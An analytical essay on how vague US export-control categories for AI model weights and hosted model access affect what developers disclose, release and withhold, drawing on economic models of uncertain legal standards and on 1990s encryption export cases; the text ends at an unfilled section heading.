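# How Vague Legal Categories for AI Model Weights Affect What Developers Disclose, Release and Withhold

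## Model weights, export rules and the ways a legal category can be unclear

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone who has a copy of them, along with the model's architecture (the design of its network) and the code that runs it, can run the model on their own machines. Training a leading model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Governments that fear misuse of the most capable models, for instance in cyberattacks, have therefore looked for ways to control who can get the weights or use the models. The legal categories they have used are often unclear in scope. It is unsettled, for example, whether a company whose model answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything under American law. Developers have to decide what to publish, whom to give access, what to withhold and which safety tests to run while the law is still uncertain.

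### How a model reaches its users

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. Users can run the model privately, retrain it for new tasks and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the file.

With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights and sells hosted access. Users send prompts to the provider's servers and receive answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, points out that users never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, switch the model off or limit the service to approved partners. Anthropic limited access in this way in late June 2026, when the US Commerce Department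 let it offer its Mythos 5 model to certain American companies and agencies, as Reddie (2026) describes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A developer can also release nothing and use the model only among its own staff.

An open-weight release sends the model itself abroad. With hosted access, the weights may never leave the United States, and foreigners get what Reddie calls "access to capability rather than possession of technology."

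A model's answers raise a separate legal question, because they can contain information that is itself controlled. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment. Each model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled, although the testers used no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test is evidence that models can produce controlled information, but it provides little evidence of how useful that information would be to a weapons programme.

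### How the export rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department administers separate rules for weapons and other defence articles, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

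An exporter first has to determine whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover an item. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign products made with American components or technology. A box of pencils in Ohio is therefore "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS could require a licence to export it, though not that one is currently needed. A software company's main way to take an item out of scope is to publish it, and a related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

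The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which assigns each controlled kind of item an Export Control Classification Number, or control number. Gravity meters, for example, are 6A007 and are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. Anything within scope but not on the list goes into a residual class called EAR99. Model weights have had one dedicated control number, 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 and formally withdrew in November 2026.

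Once the exporter has the control number, it looks up the destination. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* explains the Country Chart, a grid with countries along one side and reasons for control along the other. An X in the relevant cell means that the export needs a licence unless one of the listed exceptions applies. Even if the cell is empty, the exporter must check who will receive the item and what they will do with it, because the rules bar some users and some uses even for EAR99 goods. If the export needs a licence and no exception fits, the company applies to BIS and waits for a decision.

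Exporters are responsible for classifying their items correctly. A company in doubt has a right to ask BIS, which must reply and will either name the control number or advise whether a given transaction needs a licence. Under the scope rules, however, nobody may rely on such a reply as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. BIS also warns that its advice does not bind it to grant a licence later. For weights and hosted access, the dispute is often about whether the EAR applies at all, so the ordinary process for asking BIS does not settle the question developers most need answered.

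Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The statute's civil maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the fixed sum after inflation as $374,474. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies in 2026. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a White House budget office memorandum, Vought (2026) told agencies to keep the old amounts because a government shutdown had left no price data for October 2025. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or deny it export privileges, and a denial order makes it unlawful for other businesses to take part in the company's export transactions.

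A developer facing an unclear category has two reasons to worry about civil penalties. First, liability is strict, as Just Security notes, so a company that misreads the rule in good faith has still broken it, although the statute lets the government consider culpability when it sets the amount. Second, the maximum penalty applies per violation. A single chatbot reply is worth pennies, so the maximum for it would be the fixed sum. If each reply to a foreign user were an unlicensed export, a popular service could incur a larger theoretical liability in a day than any shipper of machine tools could. Nobody has proposed fines on that scale, but a company's lawyers still have to consider the possibility.

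### Legal release, deemed exports, publication and letters to one company

Much of the argument over AI models concerns a few EAR terms, whose present wording dates from a rule in which BIS (2016) revised the definitions. The most basic term is "technology". *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology-security agency (DTSA), reproduces the text, which defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use or repair of an item, among other activities, in any form from blueprints to conversation. The listed forms include "models", but the word appears between diagrams and formulae, so it more likely refers to an engineer's models than to neural networks.

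Under US export rules, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either to a foreign person in speech or writing. For individuals, "foreign person" broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A release occurs when a visiting foreign engineer studies the drawings of a controlled machine, but probably not when the engineer only glimpses the machine across a factory floor. Harvard Law Review recounts that BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal the technology in it.

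A legal release inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in San Francisco gives a controlled design to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, it has exported the design to Canada, even though neither the colleague nor the file has left California. The definition covers technology and source code, the instructions that programmers write, but expressly excludes object code, the version that a machine executes. Weights do not fit well as either source code or object code. Like object code, they mean nothing to a human reader, but the Harvard Law Review concludes that direct access to them is probably a legal release of technology, because the weights themselves are what is valuable.

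The published exclusion removes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Weights posted on a public website for anyone to download and pass on are a clear example. The exclusion does not cover certain encryption software or files that direct a machine to make gun parts. Licence terms that forbid users to redistribute a model would raise doubt about whether it qualifies, since the exclusion depends on people being free to pass it on. The exclusion's application to hosted access is even less clear. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly invoke it for models it had offered widely. An argument in Just Security, which concerns a model's answers rather than the model itself, is that a reply composed for one user is not published to anyone else.

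Oddly, the exclusion exposes a developer that withholds a model out of caution to more export-law risk than one that publishes it in full. Full publication takes weights out of the rules, but under a note to the research provisions, results that a company decides to keep proprietary become subject to the EAR if they are otherwise in scope. The usual justification for the exclusion, that controlling what everyone already has would be futile, applies to a new and dangerous model only after the harm is done.

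The last of these terms is the is-informed letter. Most EAR requirements apply to everyone, but several provisions let BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. The provision on military-intelligence users, for example, lets BIS do this "individually by specific notice". In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to require a licence before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models. The letter binds only its recipient, not competitors with similar products. Companies that receive no letter must still comply with the general rules.

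### Five kinds of unclear category

A category can leave a developer in doubt for quite different reasons, and the reason decides what the developer could do to find out.

Some rules leave a key term undefined. The ITAR place duties on an "exporter" without explicitly defining the word, so when a model writes out a controlled missile design for a user abroad, lawyers must infer who exported it. Just Security's answer is the company that runs the model. Good legal advice can narrow this uncertainty, and an official definition would end it.

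In other cases the wording is clear but the threshold changes. The 2025 control on weights exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A competitor's new open-weight release could therefore suddenly change a developer's obligations. The developer may know its current obligations but not those it will have when a training run finishes.

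A category can also be unclear because an old definition is applied to something new. The 2016 legal definition of "release" was written with inspections and exchanges of information in mind, and it does not directly settle whether a chatbot's reply reveals the model behind it. Closer reading helps very little because the text permits more than one interpretation, so an agency or a court has to choose between them.

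A rule may also remain in law while nobody enforces it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule containing 4E091, but a year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance in the meantime, which in practice meant guessing how long the government would hold off on enforcement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the rule in November 2026, and the agency confirmed then that nobody had ever enforced it.

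The text itself may also be secret. Anthropic's June letter became public only because Bloomberg printed it four days later. The US government has not published its framework for reviewing covered frontier models, which an executive order of the same month makes subject to government review before release. A company that receives a secret text can read it, but its competitors, its customers and outside lawyers have to infer what the government objects to.

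These kinds of unclarity overlap. The June letter was secret and also rested on an old definition, and the 2025 control had a moving threshold before it became a rule that nobody enforced. Officials may also have reasons for leaving a category open. A precise line is easy to design around, and keeping a line secret avoids revealing to adversaries what the government is worried about.

### What unclear categories could change

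Developers can respond by changing what they disclose, meaning the papers, test results and discovered weaknesses they share. They can also change what they withhold or withdraw, what they release and to whom, and whether they release it as weights or hosted access. Their safety work may change as well, including testing models for dangerous abilities, fixing the flaws they find, and letting outsiders check.

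The usual worry is over-compliance, which means taking more precautions, or giving up more activity, than the rule turns out to require. Just Security predicts that, without official guidance, some laboratories would restrict their models so heavily that the models lose much of their use, while others would take a permissive view and risk spreading controlled information. The article gives no examples of companies doing either, but the prediction is sensible because firms differ in how much they stand to lose from a penalty and from a delay.

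Safety testing can create export-control risks. A team checking whether a model will explain missile guidance is trying to elicit information that the rules control. If it succeeds and a foreign colleague reads the transcript, the test may have produced a deemed export. Models at this stage may also lack the safeguards of the public version, and foreign nationals make up a substantial share of the people who do this work in American laboratories. Universities and defence contractors handle the same problem with technology control plans, which log access, screen staff and train them in the rules. Just Security recommends these plans for AI companies. They require money and time, so a company unsure whether the rules apply might either adopt one or run fewer tests.

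Attributing any of this conduct to unclear law takes care. Most companies that keep their weights closed would do so anyway, because the weights are what they sell. A change in behaviour soon after a rule change is better evidence, especially if firms the rule does not cover did not change. Companies' own explanations help, but a company that dislikes a rule has a motive to blame it. When Anthropic responded to the June letter by shutting off its two models for every user, American or foreign, Reddie said the shutdown "may also serve a political purpose."

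## What economics predicts when a firm cannot tell where the legal line is

Companies' own explanations can be self-serving, so it helps to predict how a firm that cares only about its profits would respond to an unclear rule, and then compare real developers with that prediction. Economists can draw on theories of liability, which address how much care a firm takes when it does not know how much the law demands, and theories of investment, which address when a firm should delay a step it cannot reverse.

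### Why doubt can produce too much care or too little

If a firm knows exactly what the law requires, and the penalty for falling short exceeds the cost of complying, it will do only what is required, since extra care costs money and earns nothing. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this result fails when the firm has to guess what the law requires. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, discussed the legal applications.

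One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or by spending more on spark arresters. The law requires it to take "reasonable" care, but it finds out what a court considers reasonable only afterwards. Because of this uncertainty, the railway might escape liability even if it is careless, which weakens its reason to be careful. But each extra bit of care also lowers the chance that a court will hold it liable at all, and a liable railway pays for the whole fire, not just the part that its carelessness added. That gives it a reason to take more care than it should.

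Calfee and Craswell put this into a formula. Let x be the amount of risk the railway creates, L(x) the expected damage, and F(x) the chance that the court's line is below x, so that the railway is liable. Let x* be the level of risk that is best for society. The railway will be too careless if [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) is larger than F′(x*)L(x*), and too careful if it is smaller. The first expression is the extra expected damage from a little more risk, multiplied by the chance that the railway is not liable. The second is the total expected damage, multiplied by how much a little more risk raises the chance of liability.

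Much therefore depends on the penalty for a slight violation. If courts charge a careless railway only for the damage beyond what a careful one would have caused, a slight violation costs it almost nothing. The railway then has no reason to take excessive care and can only be too careless. US export penalties fall somewhere between this rule and one that charges for all the damage, because the maximum is high even for a slight violation but officials may ask for less. A developer that expects leniency for slight violations has less reason to keep well clear of the line.

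Calfee and Craswell show that a firm facing full damages usually takes too much care when courts' errors are spread evenly around the ideal level of care, so that a ruling is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. They also found that firms that dislike risk lean further towards excess care. A firm may take too little care, however, when the ideal is to reduce the risk almost to zero, because the expected damage at that point is so small that avoiding liability for it is worth little. This exception may matter more for AI than for railways, since many people would want developers to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse to nearly nothing.

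### A worked example

Fines for export violations do not depend on the harm done, so the closest case is the one in which every violator pays the same amount. Calfee and Craswell also analyze this case, which is easier to follow if x measures precaution instead of risk.

A firm chooses an amount of precaution x, at a cost of c per unit. The law requires some amount T, which the firm does not know. If x turns out to be below T, the firm pays a penalty D. Write F(x) for the probability that T is no higher than x. The firm then wants to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

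cx + D(1 − F(x))

If the firm's best choice is to take some precaution, it adds precaution until the last unit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties. At that point c = D f(x), where f(x) is the probability density of T at x, or roughly how likely the line is to lie close to x.

In this example, a unit of precaution costs 1 and the penalty is 20. The firm's best guess is that the legal line is at 10, and its beliefs follow a normal distribution around that guess. The "spread" in the table is the standard deviation of that distribution, so a larger spread means a vaguer rule.

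| Spread of beliefs about the line | Precaution chosen | Chance of a penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the line is known) | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 2% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 8% | 15.8 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 17% | 18.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 92% | 18.5 |

Precaution rises at first as the spread widens. At a spread of 3, the firm takes over 40% more care than its best estimate of the requirement. Precaution peaks a little below a spread of 5 and collapses just above 6. At 7, the firm's best careful option is 13.6 units of precaution, at an expected cost of 19.7. Doing nothing costs 18.5, so it does nothing. Neglect costs less because a spread this wide includes about an 8% chance that the law requires nothing at all. AI developers have this kind of doubt whenever they are unsure whether the export rules apply to them.

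The collapse in precaution depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 40 instead of 20, a firm facing a spread of 7 takes 19 units of precaution, nearly twice the expected requirement. A company that could lose all its export privileges is therefore unlikely to neglect precaution. Neglect is more likely if the firm doubts the rule will be enforced. If half of all violations go unpunished, the expected penalty falls from 20 to 10, and the firm does best by taking no precaution at any positive spread. Weak enforcement can produce neglect even when the wording is perfectly clear.

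For a developer, precaution might mean filtering a model's answers, checking users' identities, or screening staff who read test transcripts. The example assumes that each small increase in precaution makes liability slightly less likely. That assumption fits a rule requiring "adequate" safeguards, but it fits poorly when the doubt is whether serving any foreign user is an export, because better filters don't resolve that question. The developer then has only a few options, such as serving foreign users, excluding them, or shutting down the service, so its behaviour should change abruptly rather than gradually.

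### When the firm can choose not to release

Unlike the railway, which has to run trains, a developer can keep a model to itself, so it compares the model's value with the expected cost of releasing it. If the line is known, releasing a model worth 15 costs 10 and leaves a profit of 5. If the line is uncertain, with a spread of 3, the expected cost rises to 15.8 and the developer withholds the model. It would still release a model worth 25, at a profit of 9.2. Every model worth between 10 and 15.8 stays unreleased purely because the rule is unclear, even though its developer would have been willing to comply.

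At a spread of 7 the outcome is worse from a regulator's point of view. The developer still withholds the model worth 15, but it releases the one worth 25 without any precautions. These values measure what a release is worth to the developer, not to the public. A university group that gives its weights away may earn little from a release, even if thousands of people would use them, so it is likely to be among the first to hold back.

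The table also shows how much stricter a requirement a firm would accept in exchange for clarity. At a spread of 3, a firm would accept any known requirement up to 15.8 in place of an unknown one that averages 10. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* uses a related argument to explain why large, well-advised corporations accept less advantageous rules as long as the rules are clear. According to their summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a firm gains nothing from clearing the line by a wide margin, but a serious violation costs it more than a slight one. More uncertainty makes both wide margins and serious violations more likely, but only the violations affect the firm's accounts.

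*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that legal uncertainty harms firms in two situations, when regulators pursue the worst violators first and when sanctions rise with the size of the violation. Uncertainty unrelated to the firm's conduct, such as uncertainty about the agency's budget, leaves a risk-neutral firm no worse off. The paper also identifies one case in which firms gain from uncertainty, when they act only after a cautious regulator has approved. This is probably because a firm expecting a refusal has little to lose from a wider range of possible answers, some of which are approvals. A company applying for an export licence is in roughly this position, although this reasoning leaves out the cost of the months it spends waiting.

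### The value of waiting

The analysis so far assumes that the firm decides once. In practice it can often wait until an agency or a court says more, and waiting is worth most when a step is permanent. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) analyses this problem for factories and machines, assuming that an investment cannot be undone and that new information keeps arriving. Under these assumptions, an investor should commit only if the cost of a delay exceeds the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

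Published weights fit the first assumption closely. A company can sell a factory, but a developer cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a release by three months costs a developer $1 million, and that there is a 10% chance of a ruling in that time that would make the release a violation. If having published the weights would then cost the developer $20 million, the expected loss from releasing now is $2 million, and the developer should wait. A hosted service can be switched off on the day of the ruling, so the mistake might cost only $5 million. The expected loss is then $500,000, and the developer should launch now despite the same legal doubt.

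Bernanke's result implies that the possibility of good news does not shorten the wait, because a firm that commits today will benefit from a favourable ruling anyway. Waiting helps only by avoiding an unfavourable one. The result holds for investors who like risk as well as those who dislike it, so a developer's delay is not a sign of risk aversion. Expected profit is also a poor guide to timing, since a highly profitable project may be worth postponing while a barely profitable one should go ahead, depending on what the investor might learn next.

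The paper also represents the investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles. Each new event adds a marble, and the proportion of white ones is the investor's estimate of success. If the urn holds only a few marbles, one more shifts the proportion a great deal, so the investor gains by waiting for it. There are similarly few official statements about the law on hosted access to AI models, so the next one could sharply change a developer's estimate.

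This reason for delay applies only if the uncertainty is likely to shrink soon. Otherwise, Bernanke points out, it does not affect the decision to invest. A pending decision with a set date should therefore delay more releases than a rule whose meaning may stay unsettled for years. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-See*, similarly concludes that firms postpone irreversible projects while a tax change is pending, then carry them out in a burst once they know the new rate.

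How long a firm should wait depends on the numbers, but it can be a long time. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports simulations in which, under fairly ordinary assumptions, a firm does best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* develops this approach into a general theory and applies it to hiring and new product development as well as to equipment.

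### Evidence from investment

Some early economic papers found that uncertainty could increase investment, so theory does not settle the direction of the effect. The best-known attempt to measure policy uncertainty is *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* by Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016). They counted articles in ten leading American newspapers that contained a word for uncertainty, a word for the economy, and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". They divided the counts by the total number of articles in each newspaper and scaled the result so that its average from 1985 to 2009 was 100. To check the computer's selection, teams of students read 12,000 articles. An index built from the students' judgments had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer's in quarterly data.

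Baker and colleagues then compared firms that depend heavily on government purchases with firms that do not. When the index rose, the dependent firms cut investment and slowed hiring by more. This held after they controlled for general uncertainty in the stock market, which suggests that policy had an effect of its own. For the whole US economy, they estimated that after a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12, gross investment tends to fall by roughly 6%, while factories and other industries produce 1.1% less and employment drops by 0.35%. They do not claim to have proved causation, because governments also change policy in response to a weak economy.

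Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used the policy uncertainty index to study capital spending by individual companies. Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) gives their main estimate: when policy uncertainty doubles, quarterly investment rates fall by about 8.7% on average. They attribute almost a third of the 32% fall in capital investment around the financial crisis to policy uncertainty. The effect grew for four or five quarters and was detectable up to eight quarters ahead. It was significantly stronger for firms whose investments were harder to reverse. This finding is the most useful here because the theory of waiting predicts it, while a general slump would not obviously produce it.

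Elections offer a cleaner test because their dates do not depend on the economy. Freeman Magazine's *Candace Jens*, an article on a Tulane University finance professor's work, describes a study of American firms from 1984 to 2008. Firms cut capital spending by an average of 5% before an election for governor in their home state, and by as much as 15% when the race was close.

All of this concerns spending on plant and equipment, and the newspaper index mixes tax, budget and monetary policy with regulation. None of it measures how a vague definition affects a decision to publish. The nearest evidence is work by Koijen, Philipson and Uhlig, cited by Baker and colleagues, which found that uncertainty created by government reduced medical research and development at American health care companies. It is reasonable to expect effects in the same direction for AI developers, but not to apply the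 same percentages.

### Why a regulator may prefer an open category

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the usual explanation for why governments write unclear laws despite their drawbacks. A rule fixes the content of the law before people act, as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour does. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves an official or a court to decide afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules are harder to write because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards are harder to follow, because everyone has to predict the answer, and harder to apply, because a court has to find it in each case.

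Kaplow concluded that the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often the situation arises. If millions of people face the same question, it is more efficient to answer it once in a rule. If the situation is rare and varied, writing a rule wastes effort on answers that nobody will need. Only a handful of companies release leading AI models, and each release raises new problems, so a standard may be sensible there. Hosted services answer enormous numbers of prompts from foreign users, and each reply raises the same question of whether it is an export, so that question calls for a rule under Kaplow's reasoning.

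He also noted that people may find legal advice about a standard too expensive and act without it, which weakens the argument that a flexible law will guide conduct more accurately. Court decisions can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, because later firms can learn from each published case how the law applies. Private letters to single companies do not have this effect unless they are leaked.

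Another argument for open categories, besides lower drafting costs, is that companies can design products to fall just on the permitted side of an exact line. When BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it set numerical limits on performance. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower connection between chips that put it under the limit. BIS rewrote the limits a year later. The episode also illustrates how numerical limits become outdated. This problem is worse for AI models than for most goods, because a number that describes the most capable systems when officials choose it may describe ordinary ones two years later.

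A regulator that believes the stated requirement is too low may want the extra caution that doubt produces. In the worked example, the firm takes 10 units of precaution when the line is known and 14.2 when it is moderately blurred, although the average requirement is the same. But officials cannot observe how uncertain firms are, and the same blur also keeps the model worth 15 off the market. If the blur more than doubles, precaution falls to nothing. Calfee and Craswell suggest more direct corrections, such as changing the penalty for slight violations or moving the stated requirement up or down to offset the distortion, though they admit that courts and agencies would struggle to find the right adjustment. Another option is a safe harbour, in which the regulator names some practices it promises to accept and leaves the rest of the category open.

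### What developers' conduct could confirm or contradict

Moderate doubt combined with heavy penalties should lead to over-compliance. Developers would refuse harmless requests, exclude more foreign users or staff than the law demands, or build extra margin into their safeguards. Anthropic's wider safety margin in 2026 may be an example of the last. The prediction fails if companies facing such doubt and penalties do not change their practices. Over-compliance is hard to recognise until someone settles what the rule required, so the best evidence comes from rules that an agency later clarified.

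Economics predicts that firms will neglect a rule when they think it probably does not apply to them, or when they expect no enforcement. If companies spend heavily on complying with a rule that nobody enforces, these calculations don't explain why. They may fear a change of policy, or their customers and investors may demand compliance.

Developers can be expected to delay mainly the steps they cannot undo. While a decision is pending, open-weight releases should slow down more than hosted launches, and a cluster of releases should follow once the decision comes. If a developer published its weights on schedule a week before an expected ruling, that would be evidence against this prediction, or a sign that waiting would have hurt it badly.

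Finally, an uncertain line should push firms towards forms of release that the rules don't cover. Suppose a model is worth 25 to its developer as a hosted service and 12 if the developer publishes the weights, and suppose the rules don't apply to published weights. If the developer knows where the line is, hosting yields 15, so it hosts the model. If the line is uncertain with a spread of 3, hosting yields 9.2, so it publishes the weights. The export rules' exclusion for published material creates this kind of incentive, as does the exemption of open models from US review of covered frontier models.

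Publishing open weights is exempt but irreversible, so a developer has a reason to publish before the exemption ends and a reason to delay. Which reason is stronger should depend on how long the developer expects the exemption to last. A developer that expects it to last can wait for more information, while one that expects the government to end it has a reason to publish early. In that case, a proposal to restrict open weights could bring forward the releases it was meant to prevent.

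## Encryption software in the 1990s: munition, commodity or speech

Encryption software turns a readable message into one that only someone with the right key can read. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of this software first as a weapon and later as a commercial good, while several developers argued in court that it was speech. Developers often could not tell what they could lawfully publish. Some held back, and others switched to forms of publication that the rules did not cover, much as economics predicts. The government settled most of the questions in 2000, so we can compare what developers did with what the rules turned out to require.

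### How a program became a munition

Governments and armies were the main users of cryptography, the science of secret writing, until about the 1970s, according to the appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Fletcher, 1999). Universities and companies then took it up, and banks came to depend on it. US intelligence agencies still wanted to read foreign messages, and the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told the courts that the spread of encryption products would make this harder. In December 2026, the NSA reportedly asked two AI companies to pause their cryptography research.

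The State Department therefore treated encryption as a weapon. The Munitions List in its arms export rules, the ITAR, included cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" alongside tanks and body armour. Patel (1996), the federal judge in California who heard the longest of the four disputes, explained the rules in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. The list made exceptions for cash machines and some mass-market programs. Its wording was otherwise broad but fairly clear, since it is usually easy to tell whether a program keeps messages secret.

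It was harder to tell a program from information about it. The ITAR also controlled "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make or operate a munition. The regulations exempted information in the public domain, principles commonly taught in universities and the results of fundamental research, but these exemptions did not apply to munitions themselves. A scientist might therefore be free to describe an encryption method in a journal, while the same method written as a program was a munition, even if published. Disclosing technical data to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States.

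An author unsure whether an item was a munition could send it to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls with a "commodity jurisdiction" request. The office consulted the Commerce and Defense departments and replied by letter. If it classified the item as a munition, the author needed a licence to export it, and a federal statute barred courts from reviewing the classification. The rules set no deadline for granting the licence and no standard for refusing it. A wilful violation carried up to ten years in prison.

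### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. The Senate was then considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages, and Zimmermann hurried to release PGP, without asking permission, before such a law could pass. A friend posted it to online discussion groups in the United States, and copies soon appeared abroad. Economic theory predicts this behaviour when a developer expects to lose the chance to publish.

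US Customs opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and federal prosecutors in California took the case to a grand jury. The prosecutors had to consider whether someone who puts a program on an American computer has exported it when a foreigner copies it. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving reasons. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, noted in a report that year that nobody was sure whether the export happened at the upload or the download. Judge Patel, writing in December 1996, thought it reasonably clear that posting a program on a site open to foreigners amounted to sending it abroad.

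Zimmermann had spent about three years under threat of prosecution for a program that earned him no money. Because the prosecutors gave no reasons, other authors learned from the case that posting a program could lead to a criminal investigation, but not what they were allowed to do.

### A book and a disk

In February 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption algorithms. The department replied within three weeks that the rules did not cover the book, but that this answer did not extend to disks containing the same code. Karn then submitted a disk, and the department classified it as a munition. It rejected his first appeal that October (U.S. Department of State, 1994), and an assistant secretary rejected a second the following June.

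Anyone abroad, including terrorists, could buy the book and type in the code, and Patel says academic cryptographers joked about this at the time.

Karn sued and lost on every point. In March 1996, Richey (1996), a federal judge in Washington, held in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's classification of the disk. Richey could still consider Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed that source code was speech, but found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do, not because of the ideas it expressed. Courts apply a more lenient test to such restrictions, so the government needed only an important interest and a rule that was no broader than necessary. Karn argued that the same algorithms were already available abroad, but Richey refused to examine this because he regarded the danger of exporting encryption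 as a foreign policy judgment for the President.

Karn also called the technical data rules vague, but Richey dismissed that claim because the department had never applied them to Karn. Richey found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently because Karn conceded that encrypting something from the printed code took more time and effort. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government had moved encryption to a different set of rules.

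After the department answered, Karn knew what he could export. The line between print and disk was clear and therefore easy to work around, and other authors soon did so.

### Daniel Bernstein's four years of letters

Daniel Bernstein had much more trouble finding out what the rules covered. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised Snuffle, an encryption method built on a hash function, which condenses any input into a short string of fixed length. The Munitions List controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because a hash function could easily be made into an encryption method, and Fletcher treats Snuffle as partly a political argument against the distinction. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

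Bernstein also wrote an academic paper about the method, and wanted to know whether he could publish it. Patel gives the dates of his correspondence with the State Department:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1992 | Bernstein asks whether the rules cover his paper and two source code files |
| August 1992 | The department classifies "Snuffle 5.0" as a munition, leaving him unsure about the paper |
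| July 1993 | He asks again, listing the paper, the two files and two sets of instructions separately |
| October 1993 | The department classifies all five as munitions |
| June 1995 | After he sues, it limits the munitions label to the two files and writes that the paper does "not appear" to be technical data |
| July 1996 | It confirms that the paper is outside the rules |

Bernstein waited four years for a definite answer that he had never needed a licence to publish his mathematics paper. The department's own mistake had led him to over-comply by withholding a paper the rules did not cover. If the officials who administered the rules could misclassify the paper, an author could not have been sure of its status either.

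In April 1996 Judge Patel refused to dismiss Bernstein's suit and held that source code is speech. This was her first ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French, since people who know the language can read it. The government objected that code makes a machine do something. She answered that recipes and instruction manuals are functional too, and that the notes punched into a player piano roll are still music even though they direct the instrument rather than a musician.

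She also found most of Bernstein's vagueness claims serious enough to proceed. The government had argued that its definitions were clear to a person of ordinary intelligence. She called this "a bit of dissimulation, unless it is a confession," because the department had misclassified the paper.

Patel ruled that December that the licensing system was a prior restraint because it required people to get official permission before they spoke. American courts accept such systems only if officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court can promptly review a refusal, and the government bears the burden of going to court to defend it. The ITAR met none of these conditions. Three Justice Department memoranda written between 1978 and 1984 had already concluded that the technical data rules violated the First Amendment when applied to academic speech, but the government had kept the rules.

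She held that the exemptions for fundamental research and for commonly taught principles were void for vagueness, meaning that they gave people too little notice of what the law forbade. Cryptographers regularly published algorithms in journals, but the Munitions List also covered algorithms, so a scientist could not tell which rule applied without asking the department before every publication. She upheld the exemption for published material because it listed concrete examples, such as bookstores and libraries, and she found the word "export" clear enough. The definition of a munition included technical data, which the rules in turn defined by reference to munitions, and she removed this circularity by striking out a few words.

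### From weapon to commercial good

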